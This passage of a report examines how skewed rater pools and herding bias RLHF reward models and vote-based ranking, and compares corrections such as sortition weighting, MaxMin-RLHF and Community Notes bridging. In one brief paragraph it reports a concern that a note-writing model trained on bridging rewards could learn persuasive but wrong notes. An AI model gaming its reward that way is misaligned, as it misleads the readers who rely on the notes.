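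In a new experiment, researchers could randomly assign raters of known age, sex and ethnicity to judge the same answers with or without a running vote count. Both conditions would need the same mix of raters, so that any difference came from seeing the votes. The researchers would then train reward models from the same pretrained model on each set of judgements, and measure how well the models predicted the private choices of other people from each demographic group. If visible votes create a skew, the gap in accuracy between groups should be wider for the models trained on judgements made with the vote count visible.

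The condition with visible votes would also have to run in several separate crowds, as Music Lab did with its worlds. In a single crowd, the first few voters might happen to come from one group and sway the result. With many crowds, researchers could see whether herding favours the same groups each time, or favours different groups at random and so produces no consistent skew.

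## Which corrections work against which source of skew?

Most corrections fix one source of skew and leave the others in place. A balanced rater pool still lets the larger group outvote the smaller one, and a rule that protects the smaller group still counts votes that people copied from one another. A developer therefore needs to know where a skew comes from before choosing a remedy, but the source is often unclear in a finished reward model.

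### Balancing the rater pool

If one group supplies too many raters, a developer can give each of its members less weight. In the running example, 70% of raters belong to a group that prefers answer X four times out of five, and the other 30% prefer Y just as strongly. If the public is evenly split between the two groups, the developer can weight each member of the larger group by 0.5/0.7 and each member of the smaller one by 0.5/0.3. This lowers the pooled preference for X from 62% to 50% (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) and the reward gap between the answers from 0.49 to zero.

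*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* does this for seven traits at once. It uses sortition, the kind of lottery that selects members of citizens' assemblies, to draw panels from 1,394 raters from PRISM. The panels were meant to resemble American adults in ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. Each category's share of the panel had to be within a tenth of its share of the population, so a category with 20% of the population could hold 18 to 22% of the seats. The largest panel the pool could fill had 145 members.

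Many panels meet these quotas. The LEXIMIN algorithm sets the odds of drawing each panel to make the lowest chance any rater has of serving as high as possible. It then does the same for the next lowest chance, and so on. Raters who match on all seven traits have equal chances.

The "hard" version of the method draws one panel and trains only on its members' 5,737 preference pairs. The "soft" version keeps all 57,750 pairs and weights each rater by the chance of being drawn:

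soft loss = (1/k) × sum over raters of (pᵢ × Lᵢ).

Here k is the panel size, pᵢ is rater i's chance of serving, and Lᵢ is the average loss on that rater's pairs. Because Lᵢ is an average, a rater who supplied 100 pairs counts no more than one who supplied ten. The soft loss equals the hard loss averaged over all the panels the lottery could draw.

The team trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters by direct preference optimisation. It compared the two versions with a model trained on all of PRISM and another trained on PRISM's own representative American sample of 230 raters. It evaluated the models against 75 principles that about 1,000 American adults had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the models' answers to each question five times, so no people judged the answers.

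At 8 billion parameters, the hard version beat the full-pool model in 61.8% of comparisons and the model trained on PRISM's American sample in 57.6%. The soft version beat the full-pool model in only 52.0%. The models ranked in the same order at all three sizes, and the soft version's lead over the full-pool model grew with size.

The soft version's small lead is the better guide to what representativeness achieves. Some of that lead may come from giving every rater an equal say, which the full-pool model did not do. The hard version gives each group the same weight on average as the soft one, so better representation can't easily explain its larger lead. The team may have drawn a good panel by chance. Repetition may also have helped, because training went through the panel's pairs about 20 times and the full pool's only twice. The ranking did not change when the team shortened the hard version's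 training, but the team did not train a model on 145 raters drawn without quotas, which would show whether the quotas mattered. Only 56 of the 145 panellists were in the US. The test also measured agreement with principles from the public as a whole, so it doesn't show which groups the models served better.

Reweighting also makes the estimate noisier. If all raters are equally noisy, a weighted pool is as precise as an unweighted one of size

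(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights).

Reweighting the 70–30 pool to 50–50 reduces the precision of 100 raters to that of 84. If a pool is 89% male, like the OpenAssistant volunteers who answered the survey, weighting the sexes equally reduces it to that of about 39. If a group that makes up half the public supplies one rater in 100, the figure is about 4, because that one person's ratings carry half the total weight. Reweighting cannot recover the views of a group with no raters.

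Developers can also learn weights without any demographic records. Driss and colleagues adjust the weight of each Arena vote so that the resulting reward model does better on a small target set, which means that whoever picks the set decides whose preferences the model favours. With maths, science and coding preferences as the target, this cut the loss on new examples of the same kind by 15%. A target set from a representative panel might shift the weighted votes towards the public's taste, though the team didn't try this.

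Even perfect weights only reproduce the public's actual split. If that split is 70–30, the larger group still wins the vote, and training can still amplify its lead.

### Protecting the groups that lose the vote

*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) takes its aim from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, which judges a society by how its worst-off members fare. It fits a separate reward model for each group, then trains the chatbot to maximise

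the lowest value, across groups, of (average reward for the group − β × KL).

In the running example, this rule makes the chatbot write X and Y equally often, whatever the sizes of the groups. The table compares it with other approaches for a public split 70–30, with β = 0.1 and a reference model that writes both answers equally often. The last three columns show how often users get the answer they prefer.

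| Approach | Share of answers that are X | Larger group | Smaller group | Everyone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One reward model for all votes | 99.3% | 80% | 20% | 62% |
| Protect the worst-off group | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Pick a group at random for each answer, in proportion to size | 70% | 62% | 38% | 55% |
| Give each user their own group's model | 70% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Protecting the worst-off group raises the smaller group by 30 percentage points and lowers the larger one by the same amount. The rule ignores group size, so 99% of the public would lose that much to benefit the other 1%.

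Comparisons also can't show which group is worst off. The 50% in the table assumes that each group's scores for X and Y average zero. Adding 1 to both of the larger group's scores changes none of its predicted choices, but it makes the smaller group look worse off, and the rule then cuts X's share from 50% to 14%. Before applying the rule, a developer has to put the groups' scores on a common scale, which the votes can't determine.

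Small groups also cause a practical problem, because each group's reward model learns only from that group's data. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) reran the original paper's film-review experiment, in which one group liked positive reviews and the other liked short ones. The smaller group came close to parity only when it supplied at least about 20% of the data. The paper's own method has the groups' reward models share a layer that captures what all groups have in common, so a small group's data is needed only to learn what is distinctive about that group.

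When the minority supplied 1% of the data, sharing raised its average score on a film-review task from 0.59 to 0.69, compared with 0.81 for a model that knew the true preferences. On maths problems with 5% minority data, the score rose from 0.14 to 0.29. But when the minority supplied 15 or 20% of the data, separate reward models served it slightly better, perhaps because a group with enough data gains little from a layer trained mostly on other people's. Formulas generated all the preferences in these experiments, and the developer knew which group each rater belonged to.

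When group labels are missing, a developer can try to infer the groups from the votes. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, sorted the comparisons of 60 simulated raters into three clusters and trained a reward model on each. The gap in accuracy between the best- and worst-served groups shrank from 15.9 percentage points with a single reward model to 9.6. This is weak evidence about minorities, because the three groups were the same size, with 20 raters each. The single model was also right only 46.9% of the time, which is worse than chance, so it was a weak baseline.

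A developer with several reward models can sample from the mixture, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes (third row of the table). Minority answers then continue to appear over repeated use, but a user from the smaller group still gets the wrong answer most of the time.

Giving each group its own model avoids the trade-off. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, learn one system that responds differently depending on which groups a user belongs to, and the groups can overlap. They measure success by distortion, which is the benefit a group would get from the single mix of responses that is best for it, divided by the benefit it actually gets. A distortion of 1 means the group does as well as it would with that mix.

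The researchers tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, using the ratings to simulate one comparison per person. With the method, the worst-served of six groups had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 when a single policy learned from the whole population gave everyone the same mix of coffees, and 1.12 when coffees were chosen at random. The single policy therefore served the worst-served group less well than random choice did. The researchers picked the groups partly by looking at some of the ratings, so the method's advantage may be smaller for groups picked in advance.

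The guarantee weakens as a group gets smaller. For large samples, the bound on the error is proportional to 1/√(T × p), where T is the number of comparisons and p is the group's share of users, so a group a quarter of the size needs four times as many comparisons in total for the same guarantee. The system must also know a user's groups when it answers. This may be acceptable for coffee, but people may not want a chatbot to act on their religion or ethnicity. If the groups are political parties, the systems could diverge, as the simulations with mostly Democratic and mostly Republican feedback did.

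Some methods model individuals rather than groups. Few people supply enough votes to train a whole reward model, so *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) fits a handful of shared reward functions and represents each rater's reward model as a weighted mix of them. These personal reward models form a pool of potential jurors. A jury still needs a voting rule, and a simple majority vote would bring back the original problem.

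All of these methods need to know at least which votes came from the same person. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that rater identities or type labels are often missing, as in HH-RLHF. The methods also treat each vote as the voter's own preference. If voters in a small group copied a public score, a reward model trained only on their votes would learn the copied preference, and the group would get responses that fit it.

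### Rewarding agreement between opponents

Bridging-based ranking looks for a response that people on both sides like, instead of choosing between their favourites. Its largest use is Community Notes on X, formerly Twitter, where users write short notes to correct or add context to posts and other users rate them. As Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, explain, X publishes a note only when raters who usually disagree both find it helpful. The system works out who disagrees with whom from past ratings, by fitting

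predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ.

Ratings run from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful). μ is the general average, and iᵤ is how generous rater u tends to be. fᵤ and fₙ place the rater and the note on a line where people who rate alike are close together. The remaining term, iₙ, is the note's helpfulness regardless of side. X requires iₙ to be at least 0.40 and fₙ to be between −0.5 and 0.5, among other conditions.

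In the same 70–30 pool, a note that 80% of the larger side and 20% of the smaller side find helpful gets helpful votes from 62% of the pool. A second note that 60% of each side finds helpful gets them from 60%, so a simple count ranks it lower. With the two sides at +1 and −1, and μ and iᵤ set to zero, the formula fits the first note with iₙ = 0.5 and fₙ = 0.3, and the second with iₙ = 0.6 and fₙ = 0. Bridging ranks the second note higher because its iₙ is higher.

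This result depends on the neutral point being halfway between the two sides. Penalties on large values determine where that point is. The ratings can't, because shifting every rater along the line and adjusting each iₙ to match leaves all the predictions unchanged. If the penalties put the neutral point at the average rater, who is closer to the larger side, the first note would be ahead again, with an iₙ of 0.62. Bridging therefore doesn't automatically correct an unbalanced pool.

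It also leaves exposure bias in place. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that X's penalties act like about nine extra ratings of zero on every note. A note's ratings, after the formula's other terms are subtracted, must then average at least

0.40 × (1 + 9/k),

where k is the number of ratings. This is 0.80 for a note with nine ratings and 0.44 for one with 90. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 unpublished notes that met the main model's other conditions, and a third of them would have passed with enough further ratings of the same quality. Among the older ones, 44% received no more ratings from qualified raters after the first day. A well-liked note that few people see early may never appear. Similarly, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) reports that AI-written notes got fewer ratings because their writers submitted them later, which lowered their chances of publication.

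Caution also makes the system slow and selective. X publishes about 9% of notes, on average 26 hours after the post, and Meta's version publishes 6%. Laprevotte proposes publishing a note when its ratings are at least as strong, on eight measures, as those of several notes that X has already published. On past data, this rule would have published 35,945 more notes. In X's records, a sample of Community Notes raters had judged these additional notes about as helpful as the notes that only X's rule published.

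A single dimension may be too simple to describe who disagrees with whom. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the model to 213 million ratings and found a second divide, largely independent of left and right, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided people politically, X published 71.5% of those that were also neutral on the second divide, but only 11.7% of those furthest from neutral. This gap may be justified, since a rule based on agreement should be less likely to publish notes that split people by trust. But a one-dimensional model can't give a note credit for agreement between people who share a party but differ in trust.

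Bridging can't make up for missing raters either. X published 7.8% of the notes written in Greek, compared with 10.9% of notes worldwide. When the number of ratings per note is held constant, the Greek figure rises to 11.7%, so the shortfall comes from too few ratings.

Organised voting remains possible too. Laprevotte cites simulations in which a coordinated 5 to 20% of raters could suppress helpful notes, and other work in which accounts gamed the system by faking agreement across party lines. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) studied notes that X published and later withdrew. Excluding potentially polarised ratings raised these notes' helpfulness scores substantially, but those ratings could have come from raters who spotted real flaws or who wanted the notes gone.

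### Training models on bridging ratings

A reward model could learn to predict cross-party agreement. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposes this and calls it Reinforcement Learning from Community Feedback. The reward model would predict how different types of rater would judge a draft note. The iₙ computed from those predicted ratings would be the reward for a language model that writes notes. People would still rate the finished notes.

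Supernotes, an existing system, comes close to this. According to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a language model reads the notes already proposed for a post and drafts several new ones. A second model then scores the drafts by estimating how a simulated jury of diverse raters would judge them. The system uses these scores to select among the drafts, without training the drafting model on them.

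Li and colleagues see two main dangers in training on them. The model could learn to write persuasive but wrong notes, since raters on both sides can be fooled in the same way. It could also learn a bland style that offends nobody, and they suggest adding a reward for novelty to prevent this. Both dangers would probably be greater for a general chatbot. Notes are at least meant to be accurate, whereas many chatbot requests are matters of taste, where an answer acceptable to both sides may be nobody's favourite.

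Not every method called Reinforcement Learning from Community Feedback uses bridging. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses the name for a method that trains a model to predict which of two papers received more citations. Citations measure popularity and are public, so this version could pass on any cumulative advantage among scientists.

### Which crowdfunding remedies carry over?

A crowdfunding site can move money between campaigns after people have donated it. Brucato, Abouzied and Blauvelt (2017), in *Redistributing Funds across Charitable Crowdfunding Campaigns*, calculated the effect this would have had on LaunchGood, a site focused on the Muslim community. Of 228 campaigns, 37% had reached their goal. Moving donations freely between campaigns that overlapped in time would have raised this to 79%. If each donor's money could go only to campaigns they had already supported, it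 would have risen to 48%, or 43% if the donor's order of preference also had to stay the same. The gains under these limits are notable because only 17% of donors had given to more than one campaign.

These figures assume that donors would have given the same amounts under the new rules, which is doubtful for the version that ignores their choices. Redistribution could offset the effect of having poorer friends, which no change to a website's layout can do. But this scheme maximises the number of campaigns that reach their goals, so it favours those that are already close. A campaign too far from its goal to reach it could lose the little it had raised, and such campaigns may well belong to organisers with the poorest networks.

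Moving votes makes less sense than moving money, which is worth the same to whoever receives it. If a developer reassigns a vote for X to Y, the vote becomes a false record of what someone preferred. The fixed budget per person does carry over. LaunchGood donors could not give more in total than they had actually given, and the sortition method similarly gives each rater's comparisons a fixed total weight, which stops the most active raters from dominating.

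Changes to what people see carry over better, at least to public votes. In Music Lab, popularity ended up closer to quality when the site listed songs in random order than when it listed the most downloaded first. A crowdfunding site could likewise rotate campaigns through its top positions, and a forum could rotate answers. For votes already cast, Counterfactual Voting Adjustment is designed to estimate what the votes would have been under a fairer display.

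A site can also change whose votes control the display. *Cura* (He, Gordon and colleagues, 2023) describes a system for online communities that shows a post prominently only if enough chosen "curators" have upvoted it or probably would. The system predicts their votes from those of other members. On Reddit data, it predicted individual votes with 82% accuracy, compared with 66% for following the majority. The curators could be a panel of minority members or the whole community, including people who read but rarely vote. On a crowdfunding site, they could be a representative sample of donors, though the paper tests the system only on Reddit data. The system learns from votes that people cast while scores were visible, so it may reproduce their herding even as it corrects for who votes most.

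In a curation loop, the model determines what users see because it writes the candidates. Developers can limit the drift by mixing in reference data or correct for exposure directly. In the two-answer loop, X's share grew each round because more users saw two copies of X and had to pick one. If the developer counts only the choices of users who saw one X and one Y, X wins 62% of those choices in every round. If the model writes X and Y in those proportions, X's share stays at 62%. Users in the smaller group then keep getting the answer they prefer 43% of the time, whereas without the correction that rate falls to 23% by the twelfth round.
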